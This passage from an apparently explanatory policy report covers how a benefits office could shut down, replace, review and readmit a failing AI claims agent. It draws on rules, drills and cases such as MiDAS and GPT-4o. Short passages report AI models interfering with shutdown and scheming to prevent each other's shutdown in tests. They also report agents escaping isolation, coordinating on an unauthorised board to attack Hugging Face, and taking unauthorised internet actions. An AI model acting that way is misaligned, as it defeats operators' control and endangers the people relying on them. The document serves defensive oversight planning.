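Deleting an agent's account may not be enough to stop it. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight gives the example of an agent that has an identity in Entra, Microsoft's access service, but also works in Google Cloud. Google Cloud has been set to trust the agent's Entra token, and staff need to remove that setting too. Some systems also accept a token until it expires, even if the account behind it has been revoked. If tokens last an hour and the housing agent works around the clock, it could handle about 18 more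 claims. That is a small problem for a benefits office, but the same delay could be serious if the agent moves money between banks.

The SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, suggests that organisations ask how long it would take to replace every credential and when they last actually did so. An organisation that has never tried may not discover that its payroll system also depends on an old key until it replaces that key.

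#### How long to watch for activity

A quiet afternoon is poor evidence that an agent has stopped. If it sends reminders on the first of each month, staff need to watch past the next first of the month. An irregular process is harder to rule out. If leftover software acts at random *r* times a day on average, the chance of seeing nothing for *t* days is

*e^(−rt)*

The office should check the logs for at least three weeks after it cuts access, because software that acts about once a week would do nothing for a whole week 37% of the time, and for three weeks 5% of the time. It should look for failed logins as well as successful ones, because a failed login from the agent's old account means a copy is still running somewhere.

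### Cutting access at the systems the agent uses

An agent consists of an AI model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that telling an agent to stop does little if it can still use its tools. The model may misread the instruction, or a second copy may never receive it. Some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests, according to SOFX's *AI models secretly schemed to prevent each other from being shut down*. If the claims system blocks the agent's account, the office can protect that system without relying on the model to cooperate.

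The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in August 2026, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. The centre said that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the computers that run their models, as well as stop the agents' own processes. An agent cannot work out what to do next without its model, or reach claimants' records without network access. Neither measure recalls a payment instruction that another system has already accepted, so staff still have to check the payment system.

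The office can still start by telling the agent to finish its current payment and take no new work, which may leave less work unfinished. It should allow a few minutes for this and then cut access whether or not the agent has complied. Staff also need to turn off any software that automatically restarts programs after a crash, because it could treat the shutdown as a crash and restart the agent.

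### Australian and Singaporean rules

Statement 41 of Australia's AI technical standard covers shutting down an AI system. The Digital Transformation Agency requires government agencies to disable computing resources dedicated to the system and securely decommission or repurpose its individual and shared components. This involves wiping servers and storage, reconfiguring equipment for other uses, and ending cloud services so that no data remains. Agencies must also keep compliance records, including those from the retirement itself, for later audits.

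An addendum extends the last requirement to each agent's processes, memory, tools and logs. The Digital Transformation Agency lets agencies remove or repurpose the tools and logs.

These rules cover machines and data thoroughly, but neither Statement 41 nor its addendum mentions revoking credentials or confirming that activity has stopped. An agency could wipe every server while a key the agent had used still opened the income records. The addendum's instruction on logs is also hard to reconcile with the duty to keep records, so an agency should copy the logs to its archive before removing them from the agent's systems. Pocknell describes a clean-up so complete that it is almost as if the agent had never existed. That is the right aim for access, but after a failed audit the benefits office needs the agent's records to find the people the agent harmed.

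Singapore's January 2026 framework focuses on agents that malfunction during use. It covers agents that an organisation builds or buys, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

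The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, matches the response to the danger. Staff can review a minor alert at a scheduled time, while a more serious one might halt the agent until a person has assessed it. For a catastrophic malfunction, organisations should consider terminating the agent and using a fallback. IMDA also wants each agent to have its own identity, linked where accountability requires it to a supervising agent, a person or a department. It acknowledges that current identity systems do not work well when agents start other agents, which would make it harder to find every agent the housing agent had started.

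IMDA advises buyers to check whether a product offers an identity token for each agent and keys that give access to only certain functions. If it does not, the buyer should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

IMDA updated the framework in May. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version adds guidance on whether to enforce controls through the system's structure or fixed rules, or to rely on a model or its instructions. It also lists access controls and logging among an agent's core components, which should encourage developers to include them from the start.

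Australia's rules are mandatory for agencies and cover the end of a system's life, whereas Singapore's are voluntary and more useful in an emergency. The benefits office could use Singapore's to plan a suspension and Australia's to clear up after a withdrawal. But neither Statement 41 nor Singapore's January text explains how to confirm that an agent has stopped.

### The stand-down drill

On November 3, 2026, Homeland Security Newswire published a proposal for a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to every system and stopped all activity. The article argues that organisations should give agents no system access until they are sure the agents will obey. This condition is strict, but an organisation could meet it by running the drill in a test system before the agent starts work.

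Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a similar drill for internet providers in more detail. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a pending notice to a supplier and a queued account update, and withdraws permission halfway through. A green light on a dashboard does not count as proof, so someone then checks independently whether the pending actions stopped, the credentials no longer worked, the agent's delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

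#### Why groups need testing together

The drill has to include groups of agents because agents can do things together that tests of single agents miss. Homeland Security Newswire cites OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of July 2026, in which agents that were supposed to be cut off from the internet escaped and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then took part in the attack. OpenAI has said that these were research systems with reduced safeguards. The incident shows that agents can cooperate in ways their operator did not plan, but it did not test a stop order, so it does not show how often such orders fail.

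A benefits office has a more ordinary reason to test agents in groups, because one agent's work can continue through another after the first has stopped. Suppose the housing agent writes letters and passes them to a separate agent that sends post for five departments. If the office tests the housing agent alone, the agent stops at once and passes. In real use, the post agent would still hold 340 of the housing agent's letters and send them from its own account. Testing every pair of 12 agents would take 66 drills. It is easier to run all 12 in a test system, stop the housing agent, and see what the other 11 do. The office should then stop the whole group.

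#### What counts as a pass

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes that people must be able to stop harmful actions within the time the mission requires. A drill therefore needs a deadline. The housing agent could pass if, within five minutes of the order:

- every system rejects its accounts, keys and tokens
- none of its waiting letters, payments or scheduled jobs takes effect, unless a caseworker releases it
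- no other agent acts on its behalf
- records that neither the agent nor its provider controls confirm the result

A single letter sent after the switch-off would be a failure. The post agent must also keep working for the other departments, or the office will hesitate to use the off switch when it needs to.

One successful drill is weak evidence that the shutdown works. Even ten in a row would show with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 26% of the time. The office should therefore repeat the drill at unannounced times and whenever the agent gains a new tool. In voluntary practices from October 2026, three US agencies similarly advise companies that train and evaluate highly capable AI to check that shutdown mechanisms and monitors work before restarting agents after an incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

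### What each party can switch off

| Party | What it can switch off | What it usually cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The agent's accounts, tools and network access in the deployer's own systems | Copies and data on the provider's servers |
| Provider | The service, for one customer or for all of them | Instructions that a customer's systems have already accepted, and copies that customers run themselves |
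| Regulator | Usually nothing directly, but it can order a deployer or provider to act | Companies outside its jurisdiction, and agents it does not know about |

The benefits office can keep the agent away from housing claims on its own, but it needs the provider to stop the copies on the provider's servers and to return or delete claimants' data. A regulator could act more directly if every agent had to work through a central system that the regulator controlled. That would go further than the UAE's monitoring of agents.

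Two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill from September proposes an "emergency button". These proposals could help in a national emergency, but a duty to let each customer stop its own agent would be more useful to the benefits office.

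### When the off switch doesn't reach far enough

#### An agent inside a supplier's product

If the housing agent is a feature of the case-management software that all the caseworkers use, turning off the software stops their work too. IT Brew asks whether the software company or the customer's head of IT should switch off such an agent. The purchase contract should settle this by giving the customer a separate switch for the agent. The agent also needs its own account, because if it works through caseworkers' logins, the office can't block it without blocking the caseworkers too. A software update could turn the agent back on, so the office should check after each update that it is still off.

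#### One model and many deployers

If 60 organisations use agents that run on the same model, the provider can close the benefits office's account without affecting the other 59. The withdrawal order should cover any agent with the same model and instructions. Otherwise, the provider could offer the office the same agent under a new name.

One company may run the platform and another may have built the agent, and each may expect the other to switch it off. Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework separates the responsibilities of platform providers from those of system providers and app developers, according to Baker McKenzie. A contract could use the same division to specify who must cut the agent's access and how quickly.

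#### Agents that staff set up themselves

Withdrawing an agent may encourage caseworkers to use unregistered ones. The caseworkers have thousands more claims to decide, and one of them might connect a personal AI agent to the claims system to draft refusals. That agent would use the caseworker's own login, so revoking the official agent's credentials would not stop it.

Many managers probably overestimate how well they could deal with rogue agents. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey by WanAware in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could root out such agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. WanAware sells monitoring software, so it benefits from reporting this gap.

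Blocking a product by name is not enough, because the block can miss variants. Singapore's cybersecurity agency warned organisations about OpenClaw, agent software that people can install themselves. Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents* notes that variants such as NanoClaw and Nvidia's NemoClaw have appeared since its launch. The office would do better to look for unusual activity in its own systems. At 40 minutes a claim, a caseworker can decide about ten claims in a seven-hour day, so an account that opens 200 claims a day is probably operated by software. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular favours sending agents' requests through a gateway that can detect sudden increases in activity or unusually large downloads, according to IT Brew.

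Staff will be more willing to report their own agents if the office does not punish them for it. A caseworker who fears dismissal may delete the agent, along with the only record of the claims it worked on.

#### Agents that run from another country

If the provider runs the housing agent from abroad, the office can still block the agent's accounts because it owns the claims and payment systems. The office may find it much harder to confirm that a foreign company has deleted claimants' records. It can reduce the risk that the company keeps them by letting the agent look up only one record at a time and forbidding it to store copies. A regulator is in a weaker position because a company with no staff or assets in the country may ignore its order. The regulator may then have to order local organisations to stop using the agent.

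#### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, and the developer cannot switch those copies off. Gulf News distinguishes between stopping a business's own AI service and stopping every copy of a model elsewhere. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally.

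Copies of a model that the provider cannot disable are a serious problem for a government that wants to stop every use of a dangerous model. They matter less when an office withdraws an agent after a failed scorecard, because a copy on someone else's computer cannot decide a housing claim without access to the office's systems. A copy on the office's own computers is a bigger risk, and the office's IT staff must find and stop it themselves because the provider cannot.

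### The harm from an abrupt stop

An agent may be partway through an important task when staff cut its access. If the housing agent has sent an approval letter but not the payment instruction, the claimant expects money that never arrives. If it has sent the instruction but not recorded it, a caseworker might pay the claimant twice. Giving each payment a unique reference number lets the payment system reject duplicates.

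Before stopping the agent, staff should pause the deadlines on the 250 claims that are waiting for documents. Otherwise, if nobody reads the replies and the claims system automatically closes files when their deadlines pass, eligible people will lose support. Other services may also depend on the agent, such as a homelessness team that uses its decisions to find people at risk of eviction.

The office should stop the agent at once, without first settling its open work, when

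*r × t > C*

where *r* is the number of people the running agent harms per hour, *t* is the extra time an orderly stop would take, and *C* is the number of people an abrupt stop would harm. Even with its full authority, the housing agent harms only about four more people in a working day than caseworkers would. If an abrupt stop delayed all 150 approved payments and 5% of those claimants missed their rent as a result, it would harm about eight. A one-day orderly stop is therefore better. It is better still if the office immediately removes the agent's power to refuse claims and lets only the approved payments go through.

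In an emergency like the earlier one, in which the agent cancelled 300 payments in an hour, staff can cut access first and sort out the unfinished payments afterwards. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would affect 50 people, and a delay of a full working day would affect more than 2,000.

The UK's AI Security Institute quickly stopped agents in a case where doing so caused little disruption, because no public service depended on them. Eurasia Review reports that the agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. It noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

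But if staff quickly shut down the machine that runs the housing agent, they may lose the only record of what it was doing when the payments failed. The Vanguard USA reports that the US agencies' practices call for companies to preserve model weights and computing environments as far as an investigation requires. The benefits office can often do this without leaving claimants at risk. It can first block the agent's accounts and network access, leave the isolated machine on while a technician copies its memory, and then switch it off.

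## Replacing the service, reviewing past decisions and readmitting the agent

After the housing agent is switched off, about 3,080 claims still arrive each week. At 40 minutes a claim, the benefits office needs 59 full-time caseworkers to decide them. The office may have had that many when it bought the agent, but it could have far fewer a few years later.

### How dependence weakens the sanction

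An office that buys an agent to save money will probably not replace the caseworkers who leave. Suppose only ten remain after five years. They see only the difficult claims that the agent hands over, and the newest of them learned the job by checking the agent's proposals. The office has also ended the contract for its old claims software. If it withdrew the agent, the ten caseworkers could decide about 525 claims a week, and more than 10,000 people would be waiting within a month. The head of the office could still legally order the withdrawal, but the office could hardly cope with the backlog.

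The provider can work this out too. If it fears no other sanction and the costs are those of the earlier example, it gains from making a repair only if it expects the office to withdraw the agent after at least 30% of exposed failures. An office with ten caseworkers would struggle to convince the provider that it would do so.

Dependence also weakens the office when it negotiates the price. According to ExecutiveGov, GAO chief scientist Sterling Thomas said that US federal agencies have relied heavily on trial periods and discounts from AI companies and will pay full price as these end. An agency that has already lost its staff may have to accept the increase.

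Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He told a conference on October 21, 2026 that "we just don't have the resources anymore", Will reported. He wants agents to do the work with minimal privileges and then report back to staff. He would let them run without a person only if the agency had good risk management and a well-protected network. This is one official's view, and a US Customs and Border Protection adviser at the same event favoured keeping humans in the loop.

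Staffing figures support his complaint about resources. Between mid-January and mid-June 2025, 20,300 of the department's roughly 110,300 employees left, according to American Ag Network's *USDA Workforce Fell by More Than 20,000 Employees in 2025*. The department's conservation service had 8,882 employees in June 2026, down from an average of 10,698 from 2020 to 2025. Farm Policy News' *Farmers Struggling to Get Services from Depleted USDA Workforce* describes an office that now overlooks crucial steps when it verifies farmers' practices. These reports don't cover AI agents, but USDA warns in its AI compliance plan that limited funding and resources increase the risk of improper deployments. A staff shortage can therefore make an agent both more likely to fail and harder to withdraw.

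### What keeps withdrawal possible

The benefits office can avoid this position if it pays for a fallback from the day the agent starts work. In the invented office, the costs might look like this:

| Measure | What the office does | Yearly cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained staff | 15 caseworkers decide a random quarter of all claims | £820,000 | They cannot take on the other three quarters |
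| Second supplier | Another company's agent decides a tenth of the claims | £300,000 | It may run on the same AI model and share its faults |
| Portable data | The office's own system receives a daily copy of every open claim, with its documents and history | £20,000 | Nobody may notice a broken copy until the office needs it |
| Rehearsals | Twice a year, the agents stop for a day and staff borrowed from other departments help to decide that day's 616 claims | £25,000 | Borrowed staff may manage for a day but not for months |

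The retained caseworkers should receive a random share of claims so that they keep up their skills on ordinary cases. Their work also gives the auditor a current human error rate to compare with the agent's.

With four years left on the £6 million contract, the agent costs £1.5 million a year. Caseworkers would cost £3.2 million to do the same work, so the agent seems to save £1.7 million. But the fallback costs almost £1.2 million, which reduces the saving to little more than £500,000. An official who promised the larger saving will be tempted to cut the fallback, especially after a few years in which nobody needed it. The office should therefore include the fallback's cost in the original business case.

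ExecutiveGov reported that Justin Herman of Cognition, which sells AI coding agents, recommended fixed-price contracts tied to performance, partly to help agencies avoid depending on one model or supplier. Cognition would benefit if agencies moved work away from its competitors, but the advice is sound.

Michigan's experience shows how long a replacement can take. In August 2015 the state's unemployment agency stopped using a computer system called MiDAS to decide automatically whether claimants had committed fraud. Trained staff took over those decisions, but the agency appears to have kept using the system for other work for another 11 years. It signed a contract for a replacement in April 2023, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023). Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that MiDAS had cost $52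 million, and that the state put the cost of replacing it at $78 million and expected the new system to be fully working by 2025. The new benefits system did not open until November 2026.

Staff took the old system offline for a week to move the records. People who could not file a claim that week could file later without a penalty, although some might receive an automatic late notice, according to CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*. Michigan could end the harmful function in 2015 because staff could do that part of the work without replacing the rest of the system. Before signing a contract, a buyer should ask for a system that lets staff take over one function while the rest stays in place.

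### Users who want the old system back

Even a capable replacement can upset people who relied on the old system. This happened when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, an AI model released in May 2024. The company gave commercial reasons, and GPT-4o had not failed a scorecard, but the case shows how users can react when a system is withdrawn.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, without warning. A day later, chief executive Sam Altman said that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using the older model, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025). The following week, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as a default option for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

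On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said it had improved the personality and creative abilities of its newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes people on the free plan, it understates the model's popularity among those who could select it.

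OpenAI may also have had safety reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that company officials had struggled to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. The company made that judgement in internal meetings rather than through a published pass mark and an outside audit.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, such as seeing it as a companion. Other users had spent a lot of time building their work around it, and one called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user who had thought of the model as a friend reported crying all morning.

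Many users were also angry about how OpenAI had handled the change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. About 8,800 were mainly about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, slightly more than the 8,500 about experiences with GPT-4o itself. Users also complained about the notice period and the pace of the retirement, and questioned whether the replacements were ready. People who join a protest probably care more than most users, so these studies cannot show how many users were upset.

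Claimants are unlikely to become attached to a housing agent, but caseworkers may have organised their work around it. Isolated tenants could miss an agent that telephones them every week, much as users missed GPT-4o. The office can't give long notice when an agent is causing serious errors, but it can publish the audited result, explain who is taking over and give people a number to call. It shouldn't bring the agent back because of complaints alone, since users may like an agent without knowing how often it makes mistakes.

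### Decisions the agent has already made

A failing score also casts doubt on the agent's earlier decisions. The housing agent decided about 146,000 claims between January 2027 and its suspension on November 29. If it made 11 serious errors per 1,000 claims throughout, about 1,600 people lost at least a month's support. The auditor identified only 22 of them in its sample.

#### What Michigan found when it looked back

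MiDAS began checking new unemployment claims in October 2013. It could find a claimant guilty of fraud and impose a large penalty without anyone reviewing the result. Late in 2016 the state reported that staff had re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93% of those re-examined, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

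The full review ended in August 2017. It covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. In total, it overturned 43,928 findings, or 70%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

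The 93% therefore describes only the cases the state reviewed first. The 44% may be more worrying for anyone who relies on human checks, because an investigator was supposed to have looked at those cases. According to the agency, most claimants whose fraud findings were reversed had still received too much money, but had not intended to commit fraud. However, the agency was reviewing its own decisions, which gave it a reason to interpret doubtful cases in its favour.

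The review may not have covered everyone. A state lawyer told a court that MiDAS had also searched for fraud in claims going back another six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. The lawyer who brought the case worried that some of those claimants would have no remedy.

#### Which housing claims to reopen

The benefits office should review refusals first, because they are the decisions most likely to have denied support to eligible people. If the agent refused a fifth of its claims, there are about 29,200 to check. At £20 each, the review would cost £584,000 and take 20 caseworkers about 28 weeks, in addition to the 59 caseworkers deciding new claims. Reopening all 146,000 claims would cost £2.9 million, mostly to check approvals.

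The office should first review the cases of people who are still without support. It should also check a sample of abandoned claims and reopen the rest if it finds that many eligible people gave up because of the agent's letters.

The provider may argue that the fault began with a software update in July, so the office needn't look at earlier decisions. The office should accept this argument only if a sample of refusals from the first half of the year shows few errors. Nobody audited those two quarters, and the provider's own reports missed most of the serious errors in the third quarter.

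The review will also find people the agent wrongly approved. The office should correct their future payments, but it shouldn't reclaim past support from anyone who answered its questions honestly. Otherwise, claimants may be afraid to take part in the review.

#### Telling people

Some people did not learn for a long time that MiDAS had accused them. Teddy Broe, one of the claimants who sued, owed more than $8,000 by the time he told the agency that he had not received its earlier messages, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Others took more than a year to find out, and the agency opposed their requests to reopen their cases, according to WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud*.

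In a 2017 legal agreement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency committed to sending fraud findings by post as well as email (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). It also had to stop collecting money from people accused during the period in question until staff had reviewed each case, confirmed the finding and sent a new notice (Associated Press, 2017). Two years later, the state was still looking for about 500 people it owed refunds (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019).

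The benefits office should write to everyone whose refusal it is reviewing, in a language they can read. The letter should say that they don't need to do anything and that the office will pay them automatically if it finds a mistake. A caseworker should telephone or visit people whose letters come back. The office should restart the deadline for appeals. In the Michigan case, claimants had six months to sue after they first lost money, and one of the three lead plaintiffs missed that deadline.

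#### Who pays

Michigan refunded $20.8 million from its unemployment trust fund and a fund of penalties and interest. Opposition politicians complained that the refunds left out late fees and court costs that families had faced because of the false findings, MIRS News Service reported. The penalty fund had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A government that keeps the penalties has a financial reason to avoid examining the system that imposes them closely.

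Compensation for other losses took much longer. In July 2022 the state's supreme court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for a violation of their constitutional rights if they had no other adequate remedy. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings had stopped. It covered only people whose money the state had taken without giving them a chance to defend themselves, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). About 3,200 people shared the settlement, compared with about 40,000 whom the state had wrongly accused. The claimants' lawyer told Bridge Michigan that every claimant would receive more than they had lost.

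The companies behind the software paid far less. Four claimants sued them and settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Lawyers for the companies said the companies would have won at trial.

The benefits office should pay its claimants before settling any dispute with the provider. If the average loss is £700, it owes 1,600 people about £1.1 million in support. The provider shouldn't have to pay this, because the office would have owed the money anyway if the agent had decided correctly. But the contract should make the provider pay for the £584,000 review and claimants' other losses, such as late-rent charges, unless the office caused the errors, for example by supplying faulty income records. This would also give the provider a stronger financial reason to fix faults.

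### Readmitting the agent

A withdrawn agent may deserve readmission if its provider has repaired it. The provider should first explain why the agent failed. Suppose it finds that 14 of the 22 serious errors in the original sample occurred because the agent treated four-weekly payslips as monthly ones. The auditor can test this explanation by running the old and new versions on the same claims, changing only the payslips. If the provider is right, the repair should leave about 4 serious errors per 1,000 claims. A much higher rate would suggest another fault the provider has not found.

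Next, the agent needs a test on claims that neither it nor the provider has seen. For an agent returning from suspension, the office accepted up to 10 serious errors in a sample of 2,000. After a withdrawal, the office should require the provider to show with 95% confidence that the serious error rate is below 5 per 1,000. Seven or fewer serious errors in 2,630 claims would meet this standard. Marking the sample would cost about £105,000, which the provider should pay to the office, not to the auditor.

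An agent with a true error rate of 2 per 1,000 would pass about 84% of the time, but one with a rate of 4 per 1,000, the same as experienced caseworkers, would pass only about 18% of the time. To give the second agent an 80% chance of passing, the auditor would have to mark about 28,600 claims, at a cost of more than £1.1 million. In practice, the agent has to be clearly better than the caseworkers to return. This standard is strict, but the agent has already failed two audits, and claimants are safer with experienced caseworkers while the provider improves it.

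The office must also cap the number of attempts, since an agent exactly at the limit would have a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests by luck. The provider should have to document a relevant repair before each new attempt, and the office should publish every result.

An agent that passes can then handle a random tenth of new claims for 13 weeks, about 4,000 in all, while caseworkers approve every refusal. A trial with real claimants can reveal problems that don't show up with copied claims, such as letters that people misunderstand. The random draw prevents anyone from giving the agent only easy claims. If the trial goes well, the office can restore the agent's authority gradually and commission a full audit in each of the next four quarters. It should keep its extra caseworkers until the agent has passed at least two of these audits.

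Some providers will decide that this is not worth the money, much as General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024 after California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

### Which agent the ban covers

A provider could try to avoid the readmission test by changing the agent and claiming that the ban no longer applies. How easily it succeeds depends on what the office has banned.

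| Ban on | How a provider could evade it | Who could lose out unfairly |
|---|---|---|
| The version | Change one instruction and give the agent a new version number | Almost nobody |
| The product | Sell the same software under another name or through another company | Customers who want a version that the provider has properly repaired |
| The use | Call the agent's refusals "recommendations" and have caseworkers sign them | Other companies whose agents would pass |
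| The provider | Move the product to a new company | People who use the provider's good products, such as its appointments agent |

The office would do best to ban the product from deciding housing claims and from making recommendations that caseworkers normally follow. It should define the product by its parts and history instead of its name, so that the ban also covers any agent the provider develops from the withdrawn one, until that agent passes the readmission test. The office should ban the provider itself only for serious dishonesty, such as inventing scores. That ban should have a time limit and also apply to any new company that the responsible managers start.

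Under this definition, a new name changes nothing. A new prompt (the written instructions that guide the model) or a new tool that reads payslips more accurately could repair the agent, but the ban should remain until the agent passes the test. A new model is harder to judge because it may change almost everything the agent does. The agent's past failures and successes are then equally weak evidence of how it will perform, so it should still have to pass the test.

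If the provider says it has built an entirely new agent, the auditor can check whether it repeats the old agent's mistakes. The review of past refusals should find well over 1,000 serious errors, and the office can keep 300 of the affected claims secret for this test. Suppose an unrelated agent gets 40 of the 300 wrong because some of the claims are difficult. If the provider's new agent gets 210 wrong, it probably shares the old agent's fault.

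The office should not ban every agent that uses the same model, because another company may have given that model better instructions and tools. Such a ban would also be difficult to enforce. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were building their own versions before the retirement.

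#### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial answer for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer that improves its software could end up selling a version the FDA never assessed, but requiring a new application for every update would delay useful repairs. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022 to address this, and the FDA issued final guidance on using them for AI software in December 2024.

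The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the agreed methods. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

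The office could agree on a similar plan when it readmits the housing agent. The provider could add a new payslip format or reword a letter once the agent had passed a test on 1,000 secret claims. The provider would need a new readmission test before replacing the model or letting the agent refuse a new type of claim. Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer normally runs the tests itself, but a provider whose earlier figures missed most of the serious errors should leave the testing to the auditor.

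Small changes can still add up. If an agent starts at 3 serious errors per 1,000 claims and each of six updates adds 0.5, it ends at 6 and exceeds the limit. A test on 1,000 claims can't reliably detect any one of those increases. The auditor should therefore compare each new version with the one that passed the readmission test, not just with the previous version, and continue to sample live claims.

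The plan also can't cover changes that the provider doesn't control. If another company hosts the model and updates it without notice, caseworkers should go back to approving every refusal until the auditor has retested the agent.

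## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn

The benefits office withdrew its agent because an auditor confirmed it had missed a published limit. No real AI system appears to have left service in quite this way. Several US agencies reported stopping systems around their April 2026 deadline, but none because of a low score. In four well-documented cases, systems left service in other ways: a chatbot for New York businesses, licence plate readers in Los Angeles, Cruise's driverless taxis, and Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic.

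| | MyCity chatbot | Flock plate readers | Cruise robotaxis | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent? | No, it only answered questions | No, they read number plates | Close to one, because they drove themselves | No, but developers can build agents on it |
| What people measured | Accuracy and users' opinions | Results of alerts from another company's cameras | Behaviour in one crash | Whether one technique got past the safeguards |
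| Who found the problem | Journalists, then city auditors | An inspector general and privacy campaigners | The state regulator | Researchers at Amazon |
| Who decided | A new mayor | The police department | The state regulator | The US Commerce Department |
| Time to the stop | 22 months after the first report | A day after the audit | 22 days after the crash | Three days after launch |
| Trigger | Poor answers and a budget gap | A dispute over data as the agreement ran out | Safety and misleading information | National security |
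| Replacement | The city's website | Two other companies' readers | Human drivers and a rival's robotaxis | Anthropic's other models |

Only Cruise's cars come close to being agents. These four well-publicised cases also can't show how often officials leave a failing system in use, because systems left in use attract less attention.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. On March 29, 2024, The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) revealed that the chatbot was telling employers they could take workers' tips and landlords they could discriminate against tenants based on source of income. Mayor Eric Adams, who had introduced the chatbot, promised to fix it and left it online. The city added a warning not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. But when journalists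 asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024).

The agency that ran the city's chatbot claimed that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published on December 30, explains that the agency had divided by the number of prompts it recorded, not the number of questions people asked. Using the number of questions, the auditors calculated accuracy of between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. If, for example, people ask 1,000 questions, and the agency records 910 of them and counts 870 answers as accurate, it can report 95.6% when the figure for all questions is 87%. The housing agent's provider could have improved its score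 in the same way by leaving out incomplete claims.

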